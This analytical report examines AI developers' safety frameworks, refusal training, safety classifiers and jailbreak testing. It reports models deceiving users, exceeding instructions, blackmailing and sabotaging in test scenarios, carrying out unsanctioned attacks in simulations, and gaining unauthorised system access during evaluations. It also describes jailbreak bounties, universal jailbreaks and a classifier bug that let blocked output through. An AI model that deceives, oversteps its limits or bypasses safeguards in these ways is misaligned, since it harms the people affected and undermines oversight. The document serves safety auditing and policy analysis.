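OpenAI's arrangement is similar but gives outsiders a smaller role. The Safety Advisory Group recommends safeguards, company leadership can approve or reject the recommendation, and a board committee oversees the decision. According to Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI preparedness team*, the Financial Times reported that in July 2026 OpenAI disbanded its preparedness team, which staffs this process, but OpenAI says the team remains.

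### What happens if competitors do less

Anthropic used to promise to bring the risk from its models down to an acceptable level whatever other developers did, but version 3.0 of its safety framework ended that promise in February 2026. Anthropic now separates what it will do by itself from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the industry-wide measures alone. It argues that if a careful developer pauses while others carry on, the developers with the weakest protections set the pace, and the careful one loses its ability to do safety research.

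The policy does keep some commitments that depend on competitors:

- If Anthropic has, or is about to have, a highly capable model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one, it will delay development and deployment until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained.
- If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will match or exceed their overall risk reduction, and delay if necessary.
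- If one competitor has a clearly better safeguard that Anthropic could adopt at similar cost, it will make a significant effort to catch up, but not necessarily delay.

The listed cases leave out probably the most likely one, in which several companies have highly capable models and at least one has weak safeguards. Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in unlisted cases too, but this is a statement of intent and is hard to enforce. The company also admits that it will often lack the information to tell which case applies.

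In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, GovAI judges that it is better for a company to be honest about its constraints than to retain commitments it would not follow, but worries that other companies will use the change as an excuse to weaken their own commitments. Both points seem right. A promise to pause that nobody expects Anthropic to keep falsely reassures officials, but under the new policy the strength of Anthropic's safeguards depends partly on how Anthropic judges other companies' safeguards.

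OpenAI allows itself a narrower exception. It may lower its requirements if it can confirm that another developer has released a similarly dangerous system without comparable safeguards. It must first judge that this would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and it must announce the change publicly and stay more protective than the other developer. The last condition prevents OpenAI from becoming the least protective developer, but it lets the weakest competitor's safeguards determine OpenAI's minimum. Google DeepMind wrote in its February 2025 framework that its adoption of the protocols might depend on whether other organisations adopted similar ones.

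A standard can also drift if the baseline a company compares its models with changes. Meta's July 2025 framework, as quoted by METR, sets thresholds by how far a model would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. On one reading, a model no longer meets that description once a competitor releases an equally capable one, so the threshold rises as the industry advances. OpenAI avoids this by comparing its models with the tools available in 2021.

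### What revisions have tightened and loosened

Anthropic has removed specific requirements from its framework and added procedural ones. In October 2024 it dropped two numbers from its testing method, a minimum share of computing power for drawing out a model's capabilities and a sixfold safety buffer. Its reason was that specific methods go out of date. It also replaced detailed lists of safeguards with outcomes to achieve. In May 2025 it excluded sophisticated insiders from the attackers its security standard must stop. The 2026 versions added the Risk Reports, the trust's power to request outside review, and a duty to disclose every redaction. They also narrowed the automated-research threshold, which no longer covers cases where AI greatly speeds up research but other factors hold the overall pace steady.

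Version 2 of OpenAI's safety framework dropped mass manipulation and disinformation as a risk category, and Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated them as a critical risk. By contrast, Google DeepMind included harmful manipulation in version 3.0 of its framework five months later.

In Version 2, OpenAI also promises to halt further development of any model with "Critical" capabilities, the level above High, until it has specified safeguards that would meet a Critical standard. The framework does not contain such a standard. In August 2026, OpenAI said that its Astra model might have reached the Critical level in cybersecurity. On 1 September, it confirmed this in *Path to Astra* and described the safeguards it would require. The accompanying safety report, *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), is dated 3 September. OpenAI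 therefore seems to have specified its strictest standard only once it had a model that needed it, which left outsiders little time to object. The dates alone do not show whether it halted development in the meantime.

### The decision to shelve GPT-6.1 Astra

On 28 September 2026, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had not met the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developers intend. According to *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call* (Jackson, 2026), the model was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions while pursuing a task.

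The decision is evidence that OpenAI's internal standard can stop a release. It hurt the company, coming a day before its developer conference, and some users promised to switch to Anthropic. Jackson also considers the theory that OpenAI was trying to attract interest, and points out that investors have been reacting badly to safety concerns.

Outsiders learned which model failed, roughly how it misbehaved, and that OpenAI would build later versions on the same base model. As far as is known, OpenAI has not published the scores or the pass mark, or said whether it set that mark before it saw the results. It is also unclear whether the *Preparedness Framework* required the decision. The framework calls for safeguards against misalignment in some cases, such as large-scale internal use of models with High cyber capabilities, but it doesn't set a maximum rate of deception for a public release.

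The model that OpenAI did release makes the missing pass mark more important. The UK AI Security Institute reported, also on 28 September, that GPT-6 Astra carried out unsanctioned attacks in simulations at a higher rate than previous OpenAI models. Both GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Astra thus did worse than their predecessors on some measure of staying within bounds, yet only GPT-6 Astra was on sale. The two findings probably come from different tests, and OpenAI may have weighed the results against safeguards around the model, but nobody outside the company can check whether this explains the different decisions.

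System cards help somewhat. The GPT-6 Astra card lists tests of whether the model obeys restrictions, deceives users about coding work or a broken search tool, or misbehaves in realistic work settings. It also lists evaluations by the Institute and by Apollo Research, a safety organisation. OpenAI does not appear to have published a card for GPT-6.1 Astra, so readers cannot compare the failed model with GPT-6 Astra on these tests. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), for the version released in November, includes a test called "blocker deception" that is not among the earlier card's deception tests. If OpenAI changed its tests between versions, the scores would be hard to compare even if they were available for every version.

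OpenAI said in *Managing frontier AI risk*, published on 18 November, that stricter requirements were slowing its releases. It can be precise about safeguards. According to 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, the company trains models in environments without internet access, stops the work automatically if monitoring detects that a model has reached the internet, and has a mechanism to stop a research model's output within 35 seconds of an order. An auditor could check the 35-second limit by timing how long the output takes to stop. An equally checkable requirement for alignment would name a test and a maximum failure rate, both published before the results.

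Jackson concludes that governments, not companies, should decide whether such models are safe enough to release. That would deal with the conflict of interest, but a regulator would still need a written standard. Without one, it would make the same kind of private judgement as OpenAI while knowing less about the model.

### What Measure 1.1 of the Code requires

Measure 1.1 of the Code of Practice sets out what a signatory's framework must contain. It must be "state-of-the-art" and give a high-level description of how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk. It must also include:

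1. The trigger points for lighter tests between full evaluations, with a justification.
2. The criteria for accepting a risk, including the risk tiers, and why the company chose them.
3. The safeguards and security measures that each tier would require, at a high level.
4. Estimates, with reasons, of when the company expects a model to pass the highest tier it has already reached.
5. Whether and how outside actors, including governments, influence decisions to proceed.
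6. Who is responsible for managing systemic risk.
7. How the company will update the framework.

The third item is the most useful for judging the strength of safeguards, because it requires a company to decide how it will respond to a capability before it has a model with that capability.

The documents to compare with this list are the frameworks developers publish to meet legal requirements, not their best-known ones. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, from May 2026, is both the public summary of its framework under the Code and its frontier AI framework under California's SB 53. Anthropic has a separate Frontier Compliance Framework for SB 53 and other legal requirements, and describes its *Responsible Scaling Policy* as voluntary. California can penalise a company for breaking its legal framework, but probably not for breaking a promise that appears only in the voluntary one.

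OpenAI's legal document covers responsibility and updates well. It names the board of OpenAI Ireland Limited as the overseer for EU purposes and commits the company to a full review at least every 12 months and to publishing material changes, with reasons, within 30 days. It is much less specific about safeguards. It describes three capability tiers each for cyberattacks, weapons and loss of control, and promises "appropriate" mitigations that bring risk to "acceptable levels". It doesn't match safeguards to tiers or define an acceptable level. OpenAI's voluntary *Preparedness Framework* does match safeguards to tiers, so the company could fill part of this gap by copying from it.

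The summary also gives no estimate of when a model might reach the next tier. It says only that OpenAI "may solicit" outside experts' views, and does not explain how a government could affect a decision.

It also has no tiers for harmful manipulation, one of the four risks for which the Code requires measurable tiers. OpenAI calls its approach exploratory and argues that monitoring after release suits this risk better than testing before it. That may be right for influence operations, which depend on how people use a model at scale, but the Code still requires tiers. The Code did at least bring manipulation back into a published OpenAI framework, a year after the company dropped it from its voluntary one.

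These gaps do not prove a breach, because the full frameworks may contain the missing estimates and safeguards. The Code requires signatories to give the full framework to the AI Office, but to publish only a summary, and only where necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk. Confidentiality is a reasonable reason for withholding details that would help an attacker, but a weak one for withholding a high-level list of safeguards by tier, which OpenAI and Anthropic already publish elsewhere. A fuller public document also seems practical to write. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code's Safety and Security chapter, offers wording that any developer may copy, though METR warns that the draft may not fully adhere to the Code.

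## Refusal training

Refusal training changes the model's weights, so every copy of the model starts out with its effects. Developers used to rely on showing the model examples of good refusals. Some now also teach it the rules behind them, which seems to work better.

### Examples and preferences

The simplest method is supervised fine-tuning. The developer pairs requests with the answers it wants, such as a polite refusal for someone who asks how to build a bomb and a full explanation for a student who asks how miners use explosives. Training then adjusts the model's weights to make each word of the desired answer more likely in response to that request.

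Preference training usually comes next. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people choose the better of two answers, and a "reward model" learns to predict their choices. The developer then trains the main model to write answers that the reward model scores highly. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains the main model on the same kind of comparisons without a reward model. In Anthropic's Constitutional AI, an AI model makes many of the comparisons by applying written principles.

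With these methods, the model never reads the developer's rules. It learns only from examples and scores that reflect them, so it has to "reverse engineer the ideal behavior from examples", as OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (2024) puts it. OpenAI says this leads to poor judgement about which requests to refuse.

### Training on the written policy

Deliberative alignment, which OpenAI introduced for its o-series models, teaches the rules directly. It relies on the fact that these models write out their reasoning before they answer. The training has four steps:

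1. OpenAI trains a reasoning model to be helpful, using no safety data.
2. It gives this model safety-related requests together with the relevant part of its safety policy, and records the reasoning and the answers.
3. It discards examples that a reward model with access to the policy scores poorly, deletes the policy text from the rest, and fine-tunes the model on them.
4. It continues with reinforcement learning, in which the same reward model scores answers to further requests.

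Because the training prompts no longer contain the policy, the model learns to recall the relevant rules by itself. OpenAI reported that o1 was better than GPT-4o and other leading models of 2024 at resisting jailbreaks while still answering harmless prompts. But o1 was also more capable than GPT-4o, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the gain came from the training method.

The method may not need much data. *STAR-1* (2025), an open version of it, uses about 1,000 examples. Its policies cover eight categories of harm, and each policy states an objective and rules for responding.

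OpenAI later changed how it wanted the model to respond to requests whose intent is unclear. A model that can only comply or refuse has to infer the user's intent, and small changes in wording can change what it infers. *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025) describes a question about igniting a firework compound from a distance. OpenAI's o3 model gave full technical details when the question was worded like an engineering exercise, but refused when slightly different wording made it look suspicious.

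"Safe completions" shift the judgement from the user's intent to the content of the answer. The model learns to choose between answering directly, giving only general information that stays within the policy, and refusing while suggesting alternatives. In reinforcement learning, each answer receives a helpfulness score *h* and a safety score *s*, both between 0 and 1, and the reward is

*r* = *h* × *s*.

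Suppose a detailed answer is very helpful but moderately unsafe, with *h* = 1 and *s* = 0.3. Its reward is 0.3. A general overview with *h* = 0.6 and *s* = 1 gets 0.6, so training favours the overview. A bare refusal with *h* = 0.1 and *s* = 1 gets 0.1, which is less than the unsafe answer. These invented scores show that the formula treats safety as an absolute limit only when *s* is zero. OpenAI gives that score to severe or definite violations, so the limit depends on how well the grader recognises them.

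Yuan and colleagues tested safe completions by comparing two models that differed only in their safety training. On 620 prompts related to biological risks, the model trained with safe completions was as safe as the refusal-trained one and about half a point more helpful on a four-point scale. It did slightly worse on openly malicious requests about illicit behaviour, though its additional failures were probably less serious.

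OpenAI used the method in GPT-5. Graders rated the harm as moderate or high in 14.7% of GPT-5's unsafe answers to biorisk prompts, compared with 42.7% of o3's. Human reviewers also judged answers on illicit topics without OpenAI's policy to guide them, and rated 90% of GPT-5's answers safe, compared with 85% of o3's. About 10% of GPT-5's answers still looked unsafe or borderline unsafe to them, even though the prompts came from ordinary ChatGPT use rather than a dedicated attack.

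### Why the capability remains

None of these methods rewards a model for forgetting what it knows. The reward depends on the answer, so a model that knows how to make a toxin but declines to explain it gets the same reward as a model that never knew. Safe completions may even depend on the knowledge, since a model has to recognise the dangerous details to leave them out.

*Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (Qi, Panda and colleagues, 2024) compared safety-trained Llama and Gemma models with versions that had only been pretrained. It found that safety training had mostly changed the first few words of an answer. When given the opening words of a refusal, even the pretrained-only versions mostly continued harmlessly.

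The training data explains much of this. People rarely write examples of answers that start out harmful and then turn into refusals. Once a model reliably opens with a refusal, reinforcement learning has almost no harmful answers left to penalise. *When Autoregressive Consistency Hurts Safety Alignment* (2026) makes the argument mathematically, showing that under certain assumptions, both supervised and preference training barely change word probabilities late in an answer, which leaves the original model's ability to continue a text intact.

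*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024) reported that refusal in the chat models of the time depended largely on one direction in their internal activity, a pattern in the numbers a model computes as it processes text. Later work found a more complicated structure. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) identified regions with up to five dimensions that control refusal. *Beyond a Single Direction* (2026) reported that refusal in reasoning models depends on both the written reasoning and the internal activity, so changing only one has less effect.

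Joad, Hawasly and colleagues (2026), in *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models*, found separate directions for different kinds of refusal, such as refusing a harmful request or declining a question that lacks necessary information. But strengthening any of them had almost the same effect, making the model refuse more requests, both harmful and harmless. A developer therefore can't improve a safeguard just by increasing a model's general tendency to refuse, because the model has to get better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones.

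Newer training methods reach further into the answer. *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) trains models in stages and measures how strongly the training suppresses each word of an unsafe answer:

suppression = log(probability before safety training) − log(probability after it).

Between the 20th and 100th tokens (words or parts of words), average suppression was 3.3 with ordinary training and 9.0 with staged training. If these are natural logarithms, a typical unsafe token became about 27 times less likely with ordinary training and about 8,000 times with staged training. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) finds that a model's internal assessment of whether an exchange is harmful persists throughout the answer. Its method uses this signal, rather than staged training, to bring back a refusal partway through.

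It is hard to know how far the leading models have moved beyond shallow safety training. *ShallowDefend* (October 2026) still describes current models' safety training as shallow, but it cites the 2024 work for this and offers no new survey. Outsiders can't easily check a hosted model because they would need its word probabilities from both before and after safety training.

Even deep suppression leaves the knowledge in the model. It makes the model less likely to express that knowledge, but further training can raise the likelihood again. *Deliberative Alignment is Deep, but Uncertainty Remains* (2026) attributes the unsafe behaviour that survives policy-based training to the base model.

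### How far the training carries over

A developer can train on only a small fraction of the situations a model will meet, so refusal training is useful only if it carries over to the rest. The most detailed public evidence comes from *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026). They studied harm a model does itself rather than help it gives to misusers, but the training methods are much the same.

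Researchers put Claude in charge of a task in a fictional company and gave it an unethical way to reach its goal, such as blackmailing an engineer, sabotaging research or framing someone for a crime. Claude Sonnet 4 misbehaved in 22% of runs. The researchers then trained it on different sets of examples.

| Training examples | Approximate size | Misbehaviour on the tests |
|---|---|---|
| No additional training | None | 22% |
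| Dilemmas like the tests, in which the AI behaves well | 30 million tokens | 15% |
| Similar dilemmas, in which the AI also explains its ethical reasons | 30 million tokens | 3% |
| More of these dilemmas with reasons | 85 million tokens | 1% |
| Conversations in which the AI advises a user who faces a dilemma | 3 million tokens | 1% |

Training on the advice conversations scored as well on the tests as training on the largest set of test-like dilemmas, with about one twenty-eighth of the data, even though the conversations look much less like the tests. It also produced the best overall result on a separate, broader audit of misaligned behaviour. Training on the dilemmas improved test scores but not results on the separate audits.

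The quality of the reasons seems to matter more than the topic. To make the advice data, Claude rewrote each answer to fit Anthropic's constitution, the company's statement of how Claude should act and why. When Kutasov and colleagues skipped this step, misbehaviour rose to 19%.

Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5, a released model, directly on dilemmas like those in the blackmail test, and its blackmail rate dropped to near zero. In situations far from its training, though, it still misbehaved much more often than Claude Opus 4.5, which Anthropic trained with the broader methods. An auditor who looked only at the blackmail score would have had no reason to prefer Opus 4.5.

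Models can also learn different lessons from the same examples. In *Model Spec Midtraining*, Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026) trained two models on documents about different specifications of their values, then gave both the same alignment training. The models generalised from it to different values. An auditor who inspects only the fine-tuning examples therefore can't predict with confidence what a model will do in a new situation.

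Seven months after *Teaching Claude Why*, Lindsey (2026), who also works at Anthropic, wrote in *Interpretability team priorities update* that alignment training "often generalizes poorly" and that attempts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. This is a general judgement, not the result of a new experiment, but it comes from someone who investigates the company's current models. The two accounts are compatible. Explaining reasons makes training carry over further, but a developer still can't assume that it has carried over to any particular situation. Kutasov and colleagues themselves say that a score of zero on their tests doesn't guarantee safety.

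### Checks for an auditor

An auditor should start with requests the developer has never seen, in new wordings, to detect whether the model was trained to the test. Using more requests also allows a tighter bound on the failure rate. If a model fails on none of 300 independent requests, the auditor can be about 95% confident that the failure rate for requests of that kind is below 1%. With no failures on 30 requests, the bound is only about 10%.

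The new requests should also be in **other languages**. *RefusEU* (2026) tests refusals in 12 European languages and cites a survey that found 113 of 144 safety datasets were only in English. A developer that relies on public datasets could easily miss a weakness in Polish or Greek. The auditor should compare failure rates by language, since a good average can hide a bad result in one language.

**Long conversations** need their own test because most refusal training examples are short. The auditor should score the whole conversation, since several answers that look acceptable separately may together provide the help the safeguard is meant to prevent. *ShallowDefend* addresses long conversations by having the model assess the risk before it commits to an answer.

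**Agent tasks**, in which the model uses tools and acts over many steps, are another common gap. Almost all of Claude 4's safety training consisted of chats without tools, and Kutasov and colleagues think this is largely why the model misbehaved as an agent. Adding tool descriptions to the training chats helped, even though the model never needed the tools. More recent models still have the problem. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to real computer systems during evaluations. Anthropic had deliberately switched off the models' cyber safeguards, and the models' remaining training did not stop them. Anthropic attributes the incidents partly to the models' willingness to take harmful actions in pursuit of a narrow task.

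To measure **over-refusal**, the auditor can use harmless and borderline prompts like BioTIER's, but counting refusals is no longer enough, because a safe completion is neither a refusal nor a full answer. Yuan and colleagues instead rate safe answers from 1 (no value to the user) to 4 (a full answer). Counting refusals is also not enough in tests on dangerous requests. If OpenAI still trains its models to give safe completions, some of the high-risk prompts that GPT-5.6 Sol did not refuse in SecureBio's test may have received only general information.

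The auditor should also run the same tasks on the **helpful-only model**, with classifiers switched off for both models so that they differ only in refusal training. If the helpful-only model succeeds on a share *H* of the tasks and the refusal-trained model on a share *R*, the training prevents 1 − *R*/*H* of the successes. If *R* is 2%, for example, refusal training prevents 97.5% of the successes when *H* is 80%, but only half when *H* is 4%. In the second case, *R* is low mainly because the model can't do most of the tasks, and its successor might be able to.

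Reading the model's written reasoning is a weaker check than it used to be. With deliberative alignment, an auditor could check whether the reasoning before a refusal included the relevant policy rule. But Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, so the written text may omit what determined the answer.

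### Which demands refusal training can meet

Refusal training can meet a demand for guardrails that are harder to defeat, at least on a hosted model. Developers have measurably improved it, but a failure rate near 10% would be too high for the most serious misuse.

It can't meet a demand to remove the capability, because the knowledge survives the training.

Refusal training also does not qualify as a measure that users cannot switch off, because a jailbreak can bypass it on a hosted model and fine-tuning can remove it from an open-weight one.

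## Classifiers that screen requests and answers

A classifier adds a check that doesn't depend on the main model refusing. It scores what users ask and what the model writes, so it can block an answer even after a jailbreak gets past the refusal training. *Constitutional Classifiers* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2025) tested this on Claude 3.5 Sonnet with a sample of prompts from people Anthropic had paid to attack it. The prompts drew out harmful detail about 16% of the time with no safeguards and 14% with refusal training. A classifier on the requests cut this to 2%, and adding a second one on the answers cut it to 0.5%. The attackers had often reworded their questions to look innocent, which probably explains why the rate was low even without safeguards and may make refusal training look weaker here than it is.

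### From a written rule to a block

Anthropic builds its classifiers in five steps:

1. The developer writes a "constitution", a plain-language list of forbidden and allowed content. Recipes for mustard gas go on one side and recipes for mustard on the other. The allowed side is essential for limiting false alarms.
2. A helpful-only model writes requests in every category, with harmful and harmless answers. Other programs translate and rephrase these examples and rewrite some in the style of known jailbreaks. The developer adds ordinary harmless requests.
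3. The developer trains a language model on the examples to produce a score. In the 2025 design, one classifier scored the request. Another scored the answer after every token, estimating from the words so far whether the whole answer would be harmful.
4. The developer sets a threshold. Sharma and colleagues tried many combinations and kept the one that caught the most jailbreaks within fixed limits on false alarms. One limit was that refusals in a public collection of long chats could rise by at most half a percentage point.
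5. When a score passes the threshold, the software blocks the request or cuts off the answer, if necessary in mid-sentence.

Developers respond differently when a classifier flags a request. According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), users of that model are notified and their request goes to the less capable Claude Opus 4.8. OpenAI lets GPT-5.6 users retry a blocked prompt on a weaker model. It may also review accounts that repeatedly trigger its cyber monitors, and then restrict or ban them.

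The software that blocks flagged answers can fail even when the classifier works. In Anthropic's first bug bounty, one participant seemed to have found a universal jailbreak. Sharma and colleagues traced it to a programming error that let up to 128 more tokens through after the classifier had flagged the answer.

### Reading text and reading internal activity

The 2025 classifiers judged requests and answers separately, so they could miss harmful answers that look harmless without the question. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, 2026) replaced the pair with an "exchange classifier" that reads the answer together with the request. The new classifier was harder to fool but needed about 50% more computation than the pair.

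A much cheaper kind of classifier reads the main model's internal activity. To write each token, the model computes a long list of numbers, *a*. A "linear probe" multiplies each number by a learned coefficient and adds up the results to get a score *z*, which it converts into a probability of harm:

*z* = *w* · *a* + *b*, and probability = 1 / (1 + e^(−*z*)).

The model has to compute *a* anyway, so the probe adds almost no computation. For Gemma 3 27B, a Google model, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe takes about 377,000 operations per token. A small separate classifier with 4 billion parameters takes about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

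A probe is hard to train because each example has one label for the whole exchange, but the probe has to score every token. Many harmful answers open harmlessly, and ordinary training would push the probe to score those openings as harmful. Cunningham and colleagues averaged the scores over 16 tokens, so that one odd word couldn't trigger a block, and weighted the error at each position in proportion to e^*z*, where *z* is the score there. A position with a score of 3 then counts about 400 times as much as one with a score of −3. As a result, the probe is penalized almost nothing for rating a harmless opening as harmless, but heavily for a confident false alarm.

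Anthropic's January 2026 system uses both kinds. A probe checks every exchange and passes about 5.5% of them to a text classifier built from Claude Haiku 4.5. The system then combines the two scores:

*z* = 0.55 × *z*(probe) + 0.45 × *z*(text).

If the probe's score is 2 (an 88% probability of harm) and the text classifier's is −1 (27%), the combined score is 0.65 (66%). Combining the scores helps because the probe and the classifier tend to make different mistakes. According to Anthropic, the whole system adds roughly 1% to computing costs, compared with 23.7% for the 2025 version. However, the probe alone flagged harmless scientific requests more often than the text classifiers did. A developer presumably also has to train a new probe for each model, because internal activity differs between models.

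OpenAI arrived at a similar arrangement, starting with two classifiers that read text for GPT-5.5. A fast one checked whether the content was about cybersecurity, and a slower reasoning model then compared the answer with a list of threat types and blocked high-risk answers. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) describes additional classifiers that read the model's internal activity and can stop an answer while the model is writing it.

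### What a threshold costs

Suppose a service receives 10 million requests, of which 100 are harmful. A classifier that catches 99% of harmful requests and wrongly flags 0.5% of harmless ones stops 99 harmful requests and about 50,000 harmless ones. Both rates sound excellent, yet only about one blocked request in 500 is harmful, because harmful requests are so rare to begin with. In general, if *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *c* the catch rate and *f* the false-positive rate, then

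share of blocked requests that are harmful = *pc* / (*pc* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Moving the threshold changes *c* and *f* together. Suppose that at a more permissive setting the same classifier catches 90% of harmful requests and flags 0.05% of harmless ones. It then stops 90 harmful requests and about 5,000 harmless ones. Going back to the stricter setting stops nine more harmful requests and about 45,000 more harmless ones, or about 5,000 for each additional harmful one. That may be acceptable when the harmful request is for serious help with a biological weapon, but hardly when it is for help with picking a lock. A law that requires "robust" safeguards leaves the developer to decide how many harmless requests to block for each harmful one stopped.

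By the same arithmetic, a single block is weak evidence of a user's intent. A developer that banned every user at the first block would ban almost only innocent people, so it makes sense to act on repeated flags and other signs of intent. It also makes sense to set different thresholds for groups with different values of *p*. OpenAI gives vetted security professionals fewer classifier refusals and is stricter with accounts it considers higher risk.

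### The classifier margin and the four cyber categories

A classifier margin is a band of probably harmless requests that a developer blocks on purpose, as with the stricter setting in the example above. The margin also helps protect against weak jailbreaks. A jailbreak that lowers a request's score only slightly will mostly let through requests from the margin, because the score of a plainly dangerous request would have to fall much further. Anthropic made the margin for Fable 5 much larger than for any earlier model.

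The margin makes sense only if the developer says what it is trying to stop. After restoring access to Fable 5 in July 2026, Anthropic published four categories of cyber request:

| Category | Examples | Intended treatment in Fable 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Prohibited use | Ransomware and other malware; sabotage of power or water systems; moving stolen data out of a network | Block everything |
| High-risk dual use | Penetration testing (authorised break-in attempts); writing exploits; finding flaws that other widely available models can't easily find | Block, until Anthropic has better ways to limit access to known good actors |
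| Low-risk dual use | Scanning public systems; finding flaws that other models or tools can already find | Allow many requests, but block a large fraction as margin |
| Benign use | Secure coding, debugging, installing patches, analysing logs | Allow, though the margin will catch some |

The two dual-use categories are difficult to screen because an attacker and a hired tester may type the same words. The requests differ in who is asking and with whose permission, which a classifier can't reliably infer from the text. Blocking penetration testing for everyone therefore means knowingly blocking legitimate professionals.

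Whether a request is high-risk also depends on other companies' models. Finding a particular flaw counts as high-risk only while other widely available models struggle to find it, so a competitor's release can make the same request low-risk. Anthropic's reasoning seems sound, since blocking Fable 5 protects nobody if other models can easily find the flaw, but an auditor needs a dated list of the comparison models.

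The categories make a reported jailbreak easier to interpret. "Someone jailbroke Fable 5" could mean that the model found a routine flaw from the margin or that it wrote ransomware. This ambiguity mattered in the June 2026 dispute over the model and led Anthropic to propose a severity scale.

Anthropic did not say in either post how many benign requests the larger margin blocks. OpenAI's figures for GPT-5.6 Sol have a similar gap. The company says the model's cyber safeguards block roughly ten times more potentially harmful activity than those of earlier models, and admits that this can inconvenience benign users. The increase could come from better detection, a stricter threshold or both, but only better detection would mean that the classifier itself had improved.

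### How well classifiers have held up

Anthropic's first public evidence on these classifiers came from a prototype. Over two months, 183 active participants spent an estimated 3,000 hours or more trying to get answers to ten forbidden questions about weapons, for rewards of up to $15,000. No single jailbreak got all ten answered with at least half the detail that an unprotected model would give. But the prototype refused about 44% of ordinary Claude traffic, which was too much for a commercial product.

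A more practical version raised refusals by only 0.38 percentage points and cut the success rate of automated jailbreaks from 86% to 4.4%. Human attackers did better in a public demonstration in February 2025, described in Anthropic's post *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025). The system withstood 339 participants for five days, but on the last two days four of them got answers to all eight questions, one with a universal jailbreak. The demonstration favoured the attackers because they could use an automatic grader to check whether an answer was detailed enough, and Anthropic repaired nothing during the test.

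Cunningham and colleagues later ran bounties on four designs, again with eight questions about weapons. They counted a jailbreak as high-risk if it got more than five of the questions answered with at least half the detail of an unprotected model's answers.

| Design | High-risk jailbreaks | Attempts | Jailbreaks that answered all eight | Computing cost (2025 design = 100) | Real traffic refused |
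|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate request and answer classifiers (2025 design) | 13 | 695,000 | 4 | 100 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 1 | 150 | 0.038% |
| Two text classifiers in sequence | 5 | 569,000 | None in the bounty | 28 | 0.036% |
| Probe, then probe and text classifier (January 2026) | 1 | 198,000 | None | 3.5 | 0.050% |

Attackers spent an estimated 1,736 hours on the January 2026 system and found no jailbreak that answered all eight questions. It is less clear how much this proves, because Cunningham and colleagues also define a universal jailbreak, in a footnote, as one that works on a majority of the questions. The high-risk jailbreak, which took 30 hours to find, answered at least six of the eight, so it seems to qualify under that definition.

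The counts of high-risk jailbreaks are also small. At the 2025 design's rate, 198,000 attempts would produce 3.7 on average, with about a 12% chance of one or none. Anthropic also replaced half the questions and changed the rewards between the earlier and later bounties. The evidence that the new system saves computing is much stronger than the evidence that it is more robust. It probably is more robust than the old one, but the bounties don't establish this, which matters because Anthropic promises in its safety framework that its classifiers will be at least as robust as its first ones.

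A bounty can also miss jailbreaks that specialists would find. No participant found a jailbreak that got all eight questions answered under the third design in the table, but experts outside the programme used substantial effort and automated tools to find universal jailbreaks for it. The January 2026 results predate the AI Security Institute's announcement of its automated jailbreaking technique.

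The clearest evidence on the other side is the Institute's test of GPT-5.5, which found a universal jailbreak after six hours of expert work. *Governing Jailbreak Incidents* (2026), from the Washington think tank CNAS, dates the finding to April 2026. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including in agent tasks with many turns. OpenAI then changed its safeguards several times, but the Institute could not verify the final setup because of a configuration problem in the version OpenAI provided. OpenAI says its launch version blocked every verified high-severity cyber jailbreak from separate tests by outside experts. This shows that it repaired known weaknesses, but is weaker evidence of how the safeguards would handle new ones.

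The six hours and the 1,736 hours are not directly comparable, because the 1,736 hours include everyone's time, including all the failures, while the six hours are the time behind one success. The 30 hours for the high-risk jailbreak of Anthropic's system and the 100 hours that one attacker needed for a universal jailbreak of the exchange classifier are closer comparisons. Even so, those two figures come from bounty hunters asking about weapons, while the six hours come from government specialists asking about cyberattacks.

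The question remains open for later models. Citing Anthropic's model card, CNAS reports that the Institute jailbroke Fable 5 within hours for single exchanges and within days for longer agent tasks. But Anthropic wrote on 30 June that nobody had found a universal jailbreak for the model. Both statements can be true if the Institute's technique unlocked only some of the forbidden behaviour, or if Anthropic uses "universal" more strictly.

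OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra is significantly more resistant to jailbreaks than GPT-5.6 Sol, including over longer tasks. At least part of the gain comes from refusal training. In *Path to Astra*, OpenAI says the model itself refuses 91.5% of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. So a system can become harder to jailbreak without better classifiers.

Over a longer period, the best-protected systems have become harder to break. The AI Security Institute found a 40-fold difference in the expert effort needed to jailbreak two models released six months apart. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Institute researcher Davies (2025) describes a similar change, from ten minutes to seven hours, but adds that the Institute had broken every system it tested. A model's general capability explained only about 10% of the variation in how well it resisted jailbreaks. A more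 capable model is therefore not automatically safer, and protection depends mostly on how much engineering the developer puts into it.

### What an auditor should measure

An auditor needs four measurements: the catch rate on attacks that were not in the classifier's training data, the false-positive rate on real traffic, the expert hours needed to find a universal jailbreak, and the time needed to patch one.

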